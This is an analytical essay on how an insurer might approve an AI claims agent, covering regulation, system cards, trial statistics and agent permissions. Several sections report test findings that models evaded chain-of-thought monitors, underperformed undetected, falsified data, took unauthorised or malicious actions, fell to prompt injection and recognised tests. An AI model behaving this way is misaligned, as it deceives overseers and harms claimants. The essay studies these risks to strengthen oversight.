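### Approval after the tool is already running

On 19 October 2026 the UK's FCA published findings on good practice that included firms using AI tools before they had any governance for them, whereas guidance about approval assumes that approval comes first. These firms' problem goes further than lacking a formal approval process, which the FCA had also found, because they must now review systems that customers or staff already depend on.

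The one advantage of a late review is better evidence. If the claims agent had already run for a month, the approver could sample from 44,000 real decisions instead of relying on invented test cases. But claimants would already have been exposed to any mistakes in those decisions, and the claims department might have reassigned its human handlers. Refusing approval would then create a backlog that grew by 2,000 claims a day. The firm should treat the system as a new request, but first make sure that people could take the work back, so that the reviewer could realistically refuse. Britain pressures firms to do this mainly indirectly, through rules that can make named senior managers personally answerable for failures in their areas.

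### US federal agencies

The US government has set firmer rules for its own agencies than its bank regulators have set for banks. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material or similarly significant effects on people's rights or safety. A language model that helps decide benefit claims therefore counts, just as a statistical model would.

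Before such a system goes into use, the agency must test it and complete a written impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data quality and likely effects. Someone in the agency who was not directly involved in developing the system must review it, and the agency must record that it accepts the remaining risk. After launch, the agency must monitor the system, train the people who operate it, provide human oversight and give those affected a way to appeal.

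Many reviews of bought systems stop because the vendor does not give access to the source code, model or data. The memorandum requires an agency without this access to test the system by other means, such as sending it queries and examining the answers.

The memorandum's weak point is its waiver provision, which lets an agency's chief AI officer, in coordination with other officials, exempt a particular system from a minimum practice. The officer must determine in writing that the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must track its waivers and report them to OMB. These conditions are sensible, but the memorandum also makes the chief AI officer responsible for promoting the use of AI in the agency. An officer whose success depends on getting systems into use is poorly placed to decide which ones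 to exempt. Pilots limited in scale and duration can also be exempt from the minimum practices, which leaves the agency to decide when a pilot has become regular use.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act legally binds private firms as well as public bodies. Its strictest requirements before use apply to "high-risk" systems, which it identifies mainly by listing uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. The category also includes AI that is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

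Before a high-risk system goes on the market or into service, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements, which include risk management, data quality, technical documentation, accuracy and human oversight. For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own system. An independent body takes part for products that already need an outside assessment under other EU laws and for some biometric systems, such as those whose provider has not fully applied recognised technical standards.

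Self-assessment here carries more weight than it would under voluntary guidance, because the provider must sign a declaration, keep the documents and show them to an authority on request. But the provider still assesses its own system, and outsiders might not look at the documents until something has gone wrong.

Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The system's design must let those people understand its limitations, override its output and stop it. The Act specifically mentions automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Public bodies and some private deployers, including lenders, must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

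A firm can be both provider and deployer. If the insurer builds its agent on a bought language model and puts the agent into service under its own name, the insurer is the agent's provider. The high-risk duties would probably not apply, because the Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but not the settlement of household claims. A welfare office that used a similar agent to refuse benefits would fall within the list, so two systems that make similar mistakes about similar sums could face different duties.

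An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, delayed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, a deployer that asks a provider for its conformity assessment may find that none exists.

### How the regimes compare

| Regime | Who approves the system | Evidence before use | Exceptions | Is generative AI covered? |
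|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banks: SR 26-2 | The bank | Validation and effective challenge, in proportion to materiality | Earlier use for an urgent need, with extra controls; the guidance is not binding | No |
| US national banks: OCC framework for examiners | The bank | No fixed list; controls depend on the consequences of failure | No requirements to waive | Yes |
| Financial institutions worldwide: FSB guidance | The institution | Risk assessment and performance testing, in proportion to risk | Voluntary | Yes |
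| US federal agencies: M-25-21 | The agency | Testing and an impact assessment with independent review | Written waivers by the chief AI officer; some pilots | Yes, if high-impact |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, with an outside body in some cases | Conformity assessment | An authority may allow earlier use for exceptional reasons, such as protecting life | Yes, if the use is high-risk |

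In these regimes, the organisation that wants the system, or the company that supplies it, usually decides whether to approve it, and a regulator may look at the reasoning later. Regulators do not routinely examine and approve systems themselves, the way a medicines agency does with drugs. Even under the EU Act, the outside bodies that assess systems are not regulators.

Most of the documents in the table impose no requirements on the claims agent. In the United States, states rather than federal bank agencies supervise insurers, so neither SR 26-2 nor the OCC's framework applies. M-25-21 covers only government agencies, the FSB's practices are voluntary, and the EU's high-risk list omits this kind of claim. General insurance law still requires the insurer to treat claimants fairly, but it does not specify how the approver should establish beforehand that an agent will do so. M-25-21 would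 be the most useful to borrow from, because it requires a test, an independent reader and a recorded acceptance of risk even when the vendor discloses nothing about its model.

### The case against prescriptive rules

Financial firms and many of their regulators prefer broad principles to detailed requirements, partly because the technology changes quickly. SR 11-7 stayed in force for 15 years. A 2023 rule listing the proper tests for a chatbot would have been of little use for testing an agent with access to a payments system. The OCC intends to update its framework regularly for this reason.

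The agencies observe in SR 26-2 that the same kind of model may carry different risks at two banks, so requiring the same tests of both would be excessive at one and inadequate at the other. Caution also has drawbacks. The FSB warned in its draft that an institution without AI may be less able to detect fraud, and the FDIC wrote in its request that institutions may need room to pilot and improve new tools before fully integrating them.

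These are good reasons not to prescribe methods, but much weaker reasons not to require evidence. A regulator could require someone independent to test a system on the deployer's own cases before the system is given the power to refuse payments. The rule need not mention language models, so it would not go out of date when the technology changed, and each firm could still choose tests to suit its business. M-25-21 already comes close to this.

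Voluntary guidance also has the least effect on the firms that need it most. A careful bank would validate an agent even without SR 26-2, while the firms in the FCA's findings deployed tools with no governance. Michael Woodbridge, a cybersecurity partner at Grant Thornton, told Reuters that adoption is often "outpacing the ability to put the controls in place". He has a commercial interest in this view because he sells advice on such controls, but the FCA does not.

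In October 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called on the three bank agencies to withdraw recent policies that limit examiners. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that these policies make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank and to escalate that criticism, and that she warned they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks. She was mainly concerned about cyber threats, but her concern applies equally to approvals. Principles depend on examiners who can tell a bank that its judgement was poor. If regulators weaken both the rules and the examiners, much of the remaining pressure on banks comes from courts, after customers have lost money.

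The industry's strongest point is that detailed rules can lead staff to complete forms instead of looking for faults. A reviewer with a long checklist may have no time left to read the agent's decisions. The remedy is a short list of requirements that each produce something another person can check, such as the test results and the name of whoever had the power to refuse approval. Such requirements would also strengthen the firm's validator. When the head of claims wants to launch on Monday, a validator who can cite a binding rule has a better chance of delaying the launch than one who can cite only good practice.

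## What an approver can find out about a model

A validator who can delay a launch still needs evidence to justify doing so. For the claims agent, that evidence could come from the developer's system card, the vendor's contract and certificates, the agent's own explanations, research on the model's internals, and a trial on the insurer's own claims. Of these, only the trial tests the agent on the work it would do for the insurer.

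### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 items of public information about their main models. The average score was 41. Many of the items, such as energy use, matter little to someone approving a claims agent, but the items on testing matter a good deal. Twelve of the 13 developers published results from capability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat them. No developer adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a customer cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers. Only four developers tested for risks before release and reported the results when the model came out.

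The average was 58 a year earlier. Some of the 17-point fall was a decline in disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped publishing how much computing power it used for training. But Wan and colleagues also kept only 9 of the 100 items unchanged and made several of the others stricter, so the fall does not measure how much less companies disclose, although Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) presents it as a decline in disclosure. The scores also apply to the models that developers were promoting in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since overtaken.

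Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) points out that a high transparency score doesn't mean a model is good. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while a middle group that included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI averaged 36. Before buying, an insurer would learn more about IBM's model than about models from that group, but might still find that another model settles claims better.

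Less information is available about agents than about the models inside them. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 widely used agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. For agents sold to businesses, 66% of the entries were empty. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had their own system card.

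Nearly all of the 30 agents run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. An insurer may therefore find a long system card for the model but nothing comparable for the agent a vendor has built on it. Yet the agent's tools, memory and instructions affect its safety as much as the model does.

Staufer and colleagues used public information and did not test the agents themselves, so an empty entry does not show that a vendor skipped the test. The vendor may share its results with customers in confidence, so the insurer should ask for them. The index also leaves out agents built for a single industry, the kind a specialist vendor would probably sell to an insurer.

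### What a system card settles

Developers' system cards focus on dangers that concern everyone who might use or misuse a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, covers chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, and high-stakes misalignment, meaning seriously harmful behaviour unintended by the developer. These priorities are sensible for a company with millions of users, but the card does not answer most of an insurer's questions.

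Suppose the claims agent runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, summarises the main findings of Astra's system card and compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The table lists those findings alongside the approver's questions.

| The approver's question | What OpenAI reports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Could a claimant hide instructions to the agent in a letter? | Astra resists this kind of attack, called prompt injection, significantly better than Sol | How often an attack on the claims agent would succeed |
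| Might the agent make payments without authority? | Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions in realistic browsing and workplace tests | How often it would do so through the insurer's payments system |
| Will the agent keep to its task? | Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more severe misaligned behaviour, in a simulation of over 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent | Whether the improvement carries over from coding to claims |
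| Can staff detect misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning? | Monitoring is less effective than it was with Sol | What the insurer's own checks would miss |
| Does the agent pay the right amount? | No results | All of it |
| Does it treat people who write poor English fairly? | No results | All of it |

The first three findings are encouraging, but they are all comparisons. Half as many flags as Sol could be many or few, depending on how many Sol received. An insurer that already ran its agent on Sol would have a reason to expect an improvement, but one new to agents would still not know how many bad payments to expect among 44,000 claims a month.

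OpenAI also monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use it with tools. This monitoring probably wouldn't catch an agent that misreads a policy and underpays a claimant by $300, because that agent is doing what the insurer asked, but badly.

A card can also show that a new model is riskier in some respects than earlier versions, which an approver might not expect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as "very low", but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

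### Contracts and certificates

A contract can give the insurer rights that a system card does not, such as the right to see the vendor's test results or to stay on one version of the model. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA considers it good practice for firms to be able to see significant changes to a supplier's model. Customers cannot rely on published information to track these changes. Wan and colleagues found that six of the 13 developers, including Amazon and Meta, did not disclose how they number and manage versions, which makes it hard for a customer to be sure which version it is using.

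A contract is much less useful as evidence of how the agent performs. A vendor's promise that the agent is 98% accurate may help the insurer recover money later, but the approver still has to find out whether it is true. The vendor may not know either. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on a business platform as a joint product of the platform provider and its customer, neither of whom can fully see what the other contributed.

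Certificates mostly cover a company's controls, not how well its AI system does a particular task. HubSpot, whose Breeze platform lets businesses build agents from templates, lists among its certifications SOC 2, an auditor's report on a company's controls over matters such as data security. HubSpot also had a security firm try to break into the platform, but Staufer and colleagues found that it published neither the method nor the results. This information helps an insurer decide whether to trust HubSpot with customer records, but it doesn't show whether an agent built on Breeze would read an insurance policy correctly. Staufer and colleagues found evidence of compliance with at least one such standard for 25 of the 30 agents in their index, so a certificate does little to help a buyer choose between them.

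### What the model says about its own decisions

If a claims handler asks the agent why it refused a claim, the agent will produce a fluent answer. A language model generates that answer like any other text, by continuing from what came before, and nothing in the process forces the answer to match the calculations that led to the refusal. Suppose the agent refused a claim because the letter's clumsy English resembled fraudulent letters in its training data. When asked why, it may cite the exclusion for gradual water damage, because insurers often give that sort of reason.

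Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, because the model draws on the text as it works towards its answer. However, most of the calculation behind each word never appears in the text, and the model can leave out the factor that decided its answer. Customers also may not see the chain of thought. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents displayed it along with a detailed record of their actions, while another 6 gave only a summary.

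The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card for OpenAI's newest model as reporting a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from the chain of thought. According to OpenAI, Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage.

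OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI has also found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning. So Astra appears to behave better than Sol but is harder to check. An insurer has no particular reason to think that its agent would conceal anything, but it should not treat a chain of thought that shows no problems as strong evidence that a decision was sound.

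The problem may get worse with later models. Gizmodo notes that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called monitoring a model's chain of thought valuable but "fragile". Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers of the network repeatedly, so the model can do more work without writing anything down. The AI safety experts Fortune interviewed feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all, though they did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor. An approver who accepts the chain of thought as a safeguard today may therefore lose that safeguard with the next model.

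The agent's stated reasons are still useful because a handler can check whether the policy excludes gradual water damage and whether the photographs show that kind of damage. If both are true, the refusal is justified, whatever went on inside the network. But checking refusals one at a time would not reveal an agent that applies the exclusion strictly to people who write poor English and overlooks it for everyone else, because each refusal would look correct. To find the pattern, the insurer has to compare how the agent treats similar claims from different people.

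### Research on the inside of the model

Researchers can also study a model's internal activity without relying on what it writes. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues presented a method they had developed at Anthropic in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) explains that the method measures how patterns of activity inside the network affect what the model later writes, averaged over many contexts. This reveals which concepts the model is ready to put into words at a given moment, a set the researchers call the J-space.

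The J-space seems to matter for deliberate reasoning. For example, once the concept of France is active there, Claude can use it to work out the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities.

The research offers an approver some reassurance about a model's explanations, since it suggests that a model can report some of the concepts it is using. But it also suggests that most of the processing takes place outside the J-space, where the model cannot report it. If the agent's reaction to clumsy English happened there, the agent could leave it out of an explanation without trying to deceive anyone. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) draws a parallel with the human brain, which also does most of its work without our noticing. A claims handler, for example, may not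 know that a letter's spelling has put her off.

The findings are new, and someone else still needs to repeat the experiments. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists known for the theory of consciousness that inspired the research, commented on the findings in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) but did not replicate them. They were well informed, having written the commentary after several exchanges with one of the report's authors, while Anthropic was still revising the report, partly in response to their questions.

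The insurer could not itself use the method on a model like Claude, because most developers sell access through an online connection that returns the model's output but not its internal activity. An approver can still ask whether the developer has looked inside the model for specific problems.

### The insurer's own trial

Because buyers have so little access to the model, Help Net Security notes, they have to rely more on testing a system when they integrate it and monitoring it afterwards. The insurer could run the agent alongside its claims handlers for several weeks, with the handlers making all the real decisions, and then compare the agent's results with theirs. Such a trial covers the whole system, including the instructions, tools and customer records that no developer's system card can account for.

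The insurer can also use a trial to look for factors in the agent's decisions that the agent does not mention. It could take old claims, have someone rewrite each letter in more fluent English without changing the facts, and give the agent both versions. If the agent pays more on the fluent version, the writing affected the decision, whatever reason the agent gave. This test would detect underpayment of people who write poor English before any of them lost money. Lewis Silkin reports that the FCA regards testing outcomes for different groups of customers, including vulnerable ones, as good practice.

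The trial cannot show how the agent handles situations that did not come up. A trial in July would include no pipes burst by frost, and it could easily miss a fault that affects one claim in 10,000. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Still, an approver who could have only one of these sources should choose the trial.

### Whether the approver needs to understand the model

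The approver would learn from a good trial how well the agent settles claims, but not how it does so. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in a 2019 paper on black-box medical decisions that measured performance is often enough. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without being certain why it works. They rely on evidence that patients get better. London also warned that a persuasive theory about why a treatment should work can distract people from checking whether it does.

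According to Lewis Silkin, the FCA accepts that firms may not always be able to explain complex AI in technical detail, and it criticises firms that concentrate on how a model works instead of demonstrating good outcomes. It still wants customers to know what part AI plays in a service and what they can do if something goes wrong.

The main objection to the comparison with medicines is that a drug trial tests a fixed product on a defined population. A tablet sold next year will contain the same molecule as the tablets in the trial, while a vendor may update the model behind the agent next month. A trial's rules specify which patients may take part, and doctors know which patients the results apply to. The insurer has less control over which claims reach its agent, and one hailstorm can change the mix overnight. Claimants can also adapt to the agent, as bacteria do to antibiotics. If a certain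 phrase seems to get claims paid, claimants will start using it and share it online.

The insurer can remove part of this difference. It can require the vendor to keep the model fixed, leave its own instructions unchanged, and rerun the trial before accepting any change. It can define a population by giving the agent only the types of claim that the trial covered and sending the rest to handlers. It could also assign claims to the agent or to handlers at random, and ask experienced reviewers to judge the decisions without knowing who made them. These restrictions fit London's argument, which concluded that organisations should use opaque systems only for tasks on which someone has verified their accuracy. With them in place, the case for relying on measured performance is strong for payments, because each overpayment costs the insurer at most $2,000 and the insurer chose to take that risk.

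The argument is weaker for refusals. A patient can benefit from lithium without knowing how it works, but a claimant needs a reason for a refusal so that she can dispute it. Knowing that the agent is right 97% of the time doesn't help her do that. She needs to know the policy term and the facts that make it apply to her claim, and a handler can check both without knowing anything about neural networks. The approver should therefore insist on reasons that people can check.

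Patients who take lithium may also have no better option, but for simple claims an insurer may well have one in rule-based systems, whose rules staff can read. The FSB notes that insurers have historically relied on such systems.

Understanding how the agent works would be most useful for predicting what it will do in untested situations, but even in medicine such understanding is an unreliable guide. Doctors gave aspirin to feverish children for decades before studies in the early 1980s linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that can be fatal. Pharmacologists had worked out how aspirin relieves pain about ten years before those studies, but they had not foreseen the danger. Even if an insurer had a full account of how its agent works, it should still send claims for frozen pipes to a handler until it had tested the agent on some.

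## How much testing can support a sign-off

A trial shows the approver how many claims the insurer tested and how many the agent got wrong. Even if the agent got none wrong, it may still make mistakes that the trial missed. The approver can use simple probability to work out how many mistakes the agent might make.

### The limit on a clean record

Suppose the agent gets a fraction p of its payments wrong, and the insurer tests it on n claims. If the tests are independent and represent the real claims, the chance that the agent gets all of them right is (1 − p)^n. The usual approach is to find the failure rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives

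p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot establish that.

With 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.1%, which would mean up to 44 wrong payments a month. To lower that limit to one a month, the insurer would need about 132,000 clean tests, or three months' worth of claims.

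| Tests | Wrong payments found | 95% upper bound | Wrong payments a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1% | 440 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 44 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.16% | 70 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 1.35% | 600 |
| 132,000 | 0 | 0.0023% | 1 |

A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, because the calculation must include the chance of exactly one failure as well as the chance of none. To get back to 0.1%, the insurer would have to extend the trial to about 4,700 claims without finding another failure.

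Thirty failures in 3,000 is a more realistic result for a claims agent. The best estimate is then a 1% failure rate, or 440 wrong payments a month, with an upper bound of about 600, which is precise enough to plan with. Testing works well for measuring fairly common failures but badly for ruling out rare ones.

The bound also doesn't measure how the failures are distributed among claimants. If people who write poor English make 5% of claims, a random sample of 3,000 includes about 150 of theirs. Even if all 150 tests are clean, the failure rate for that group could be as high as 2%. At that rate, their 2,200 claims a month could account for all 44 wrong payments. An approver who wants a tighter bound for a small group has to test more of its claims than a random sample would include.

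A reported failure rate of 0% means little without the number of tests. If a system passes all 30 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model went beyond its authorised target in "0% of cases" in one evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more careful. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of limitations to explain that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

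### What other evidence can add

Software engineers ran into this limit long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. They used Bayesian statistics, which update an observer's initial beliefs with evidence. If the observer starts with no relevant knowledge, then after a period without failure there is an even chance that the system will run at least as long again before failing. Establishing even odds of a billion hours without failure would therefore take a billion hours of failure-free testing, which is more than 100,000 years.

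By the same reasoning, if the agent passed 3,000 tests without a failure, the insurer would still have only even odds that it would get its next 3,000 claims right, the number it handles in a day and a half. But the insurer needs less reliability than an aircraft does, and Littlewood and Strigini accept that testing can establish more modest levels.

Approvers often hope to fill the gap with other evidence, such as the vendor's record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all n previous uses, and the observer began with no opinion of it, its expected chance of succeeding again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A vendor whose first eight agents all worked would therefore have a 90% chance of success with the ninth. Even that figure assumes that the ninth agent resembles the others, and nobody has a good measure of similarity between pieces of software.

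A good record and a clean test together justify more confidence than either alone, but not much more. In an example from the paper, an observer who tests a system for only a thousand hours and wants to conclude that its median time to failure is a million hours must essentially have believed that before testing. Similarly, an approver who, after 3,000 clean tests, expects only one wrong payment a month is relying mostly on prior belief. Prior evidence is more useful for deciding where to test. If the developer reports that a model struggles with handwriting, the insurer can include more handwritten claims in the test.

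Engineers in other fields can also test a product under more stress than it will meet in use. A bridge that holds 80 tonnes will hold 40. Such tests don't give the same assurance about software, because software fails on particular combinations of inputs rather than when a measurable load gets too high.

Finding and fixing faults during testing helps, but with diminishing returns. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew to only 3.6 times its earlier value. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, and the rest are harder to find. A repair can also introduce a new fault. With a language model, the repair is often a change to the agent's instructions, which could affect how it handles any claim, so the insurer should restart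 its count of clean tests.

### Tests that do not resemble real claims

The bound depends on the test claims being a fair sample of real ones. Developers often choose difficult cases on purpose. OpenAI, for example, filled its simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions to provoke mistakes. Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions in these tests was 4.3% with OpenAI's usual instructions on when to ask the user for confirmation. That rate does not predict how the claims agent would behave, so an insurer cannot infer from it that 44,000 claims a month would produce about 1,900 unauthorised payments. An insurer that tested only tidy, typed claims would expect too few failures.

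Small differences in the agent's instructions can matter as much as the choice of cases. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra simulated cybersecurity exercises and counted how often it took malicious actions against targets outside the exercises. According to OpenAI, it did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Since the model was the same in both sets of runs, a test result applies to the model and its instructions together, not to the model alone.

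The tests must also be independent. Suppose the insurer's 3,000 test claims came from 300 storms, ten from each, and the agent always got all ten right or all ten wrong. The insurer would in effect have run only 300 tests, and the bound would be 1% instead of 0.1%. Failures can cluster once the agent is in use, too. An average of 44 wrong payments a month could mean 528 on the day after a hailstorm and none during the rest of the year.

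Repeating one test many times gives a precise answer to a narrow question. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran a simulated research task 10,000 times and found that Astra falsified data in 17 runs, or 0.17%. If Apollo had stopped after 100 runs, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm false data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. That result puts an upper bound of 0.015% on the falsification rate for this task with this prompt, but provides little evidence about other tasks.

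### Claimants who try to make the agent fail

A random sample of past claims cannot show how often the agent will fail when people try to make it fail. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts to hide instructions in material it was reading. But an attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, someone who sent 300 letters would have a 47% chance of getting at least one through. The insurer handles about 10,000 claims a week, so it might not notice 300 fraudulent ones.

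Gray Swan, a company that develops automated attacks for testing AI systems, used 1,810 selected attacks to measure how often persistent attackers succeed. It estimated that an attacker making 15 attempts per scenario would succeed against Astra 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is a clear improvement, but the rate is still far too high for an insurer to assume that no attack will work. The insurer should have people attack its own agent before launch and ask for results by number of attempts, because a single-attempt success rate understates the danger from a persistent attacker.

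### Mistakes in the marking

All these figures also depend on the tests being marked correctly. On 22 September, almost three weeks after Astra went on the market, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a public test of how well models answer health questions, because it had misconfigured the evaluations.

HealthBench rankings can also depend on the marking scheme. Longer answers tend to score higher, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. GPT-5.5 leads Sol by 58.4 to 55.6 before the adjustment but trails it by 56.5 to 57.0 afterward. A buyer who saw only one pair of scores might choose a model because of how OpenAI treats long answers, even though answer length hardly matters for a claims agent.

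The insurer's reviewers will also make mistakes. If they miss half of all wrong payments, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.2%, or 88 wrong payments a month, even if they find no failures in 3,000 tests. If they instead mark 1% of correct payments as wrong, they will report about 30 false failures, which could make a handful of real ones hard to spot. The insurer can estimate both error rates by including in the tests some payments it already knows to be right or wrong.

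### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from its user. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often reasoned that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less likely. They could not rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

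More recent models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 records of chats and agent tasks, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about whether a record came from a test. A model's score is how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI outscored that company's older ones.

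These scores probably overstate how often a model would notice a test unprompted. Li and colleagues did not measure whether the models would act on what they noticed. They found that the scores depended partly on which model had produced the real-use records, so small differences between models' scores may mean little.

A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found a signal in the internal activity of each of six openly available models that separated test prompts from ordinary chats. When they gave each model 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, three times each, an automated judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses. The internal signal may partly reflect the style of the prompts, since benchmark questions look different from chats. Still, if a model doesn't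 mention being tested, an approver cannot conclude that it took the test for real work.

Apollo found that, at one high reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At Astra's maximum setting, the figure was 50.6%. Apollo also had only three days to test Astra, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Heidari and colleagues describe an earlier outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment because the model's outputs so often identified the situation as a test.

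There is less agreement about how much recognition changes behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that a reasoning model behaves much the same whether or not it says it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) likewise found only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently, although it studied behaviour in depth in just one model. OpenAI's simulation of its own coding work also suggests that recognition has little effect. Astra showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks and Sol in 2.8%, but when OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for severe misbehaviour than Sol.

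On the other side, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish models in commercial use from one that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. They attribute this to models' growing ability to hide misalignment and recognise tests. They work at Apollo and are arguing for more government scrutiny, but failing to detect a deliberately misaligned model is a serious problem whoever reports it. Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is, because it may behave carelessly when nothing real appears to be at stake.

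A model that recognises a test might take more care over a claim, but that will not help it read a policy it cannot understand. The trial is therefore reasonably good evidence of the agent's ability, but weaker evidence that the agent would never do something it knows the insurer has forbidden. The insurer can make the trial harder to recognise by sending the agent real claims through the usual software, with nothing to mark them as a trial.

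### What the approver can sign for

Suppose the insurer draws 3,000 claims at random from the past year's household claims of up to $2,000. It runs them through a fixed version of the agent, and careful reviewers find no wrong payments. The approver can then record, with 95% confidence, that this version with these instructions will get fewer than 0.1% of payments wrong on similar claims. The result does not support recording that the agent is accurate in general or that it will withstand fraud.

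Whether 0.1% is good enough depends on what the failures cost. If the agent made 44 wrong payments a month, the insurer would lose at most $88,000, even if it had owed nothing on any of them. Many insurers could accept that loss, and checking another 129,000 claims to lower the figure might cost more than it saved.

If the agent could also refuse claims, the same trial would provide much weaker evidence about its refusals. If it refused one claim in ten, the trial would include only about 300 refusals. Even if all of those were correct, up to 1% of the agent's refusals in regular use could be wrong. The agent would refuse about 4,400 claims a month, so up to 44 people could lose money they were owed each month. This is another reason to leave refusals to claims handlers, even if the agent is allowed to pay claims.

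## Setting limits on what an AI agent may do

Leaving refusals to claims handlers works only if something stops the agent from refusing claims itself. An instruction in its prompt is not enough, because a claimant could hide a contrary instruction in a letter and the model might follow it. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that prompts cannot reliably prevent such attacks once an agent has powerful tools. They want the limits enforced by separate software that the agent cannot override.

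### From a sign-off to permissions

Someone has to turn the approver's decision into settings in the insurer's systems. The table shows one possible set for the claims agent.

| Limit | Setting for the claims agent | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An account of its own, separate from any employee's | The login system |
| Data | Read access to household policies and to the claim in hand | The customer database |
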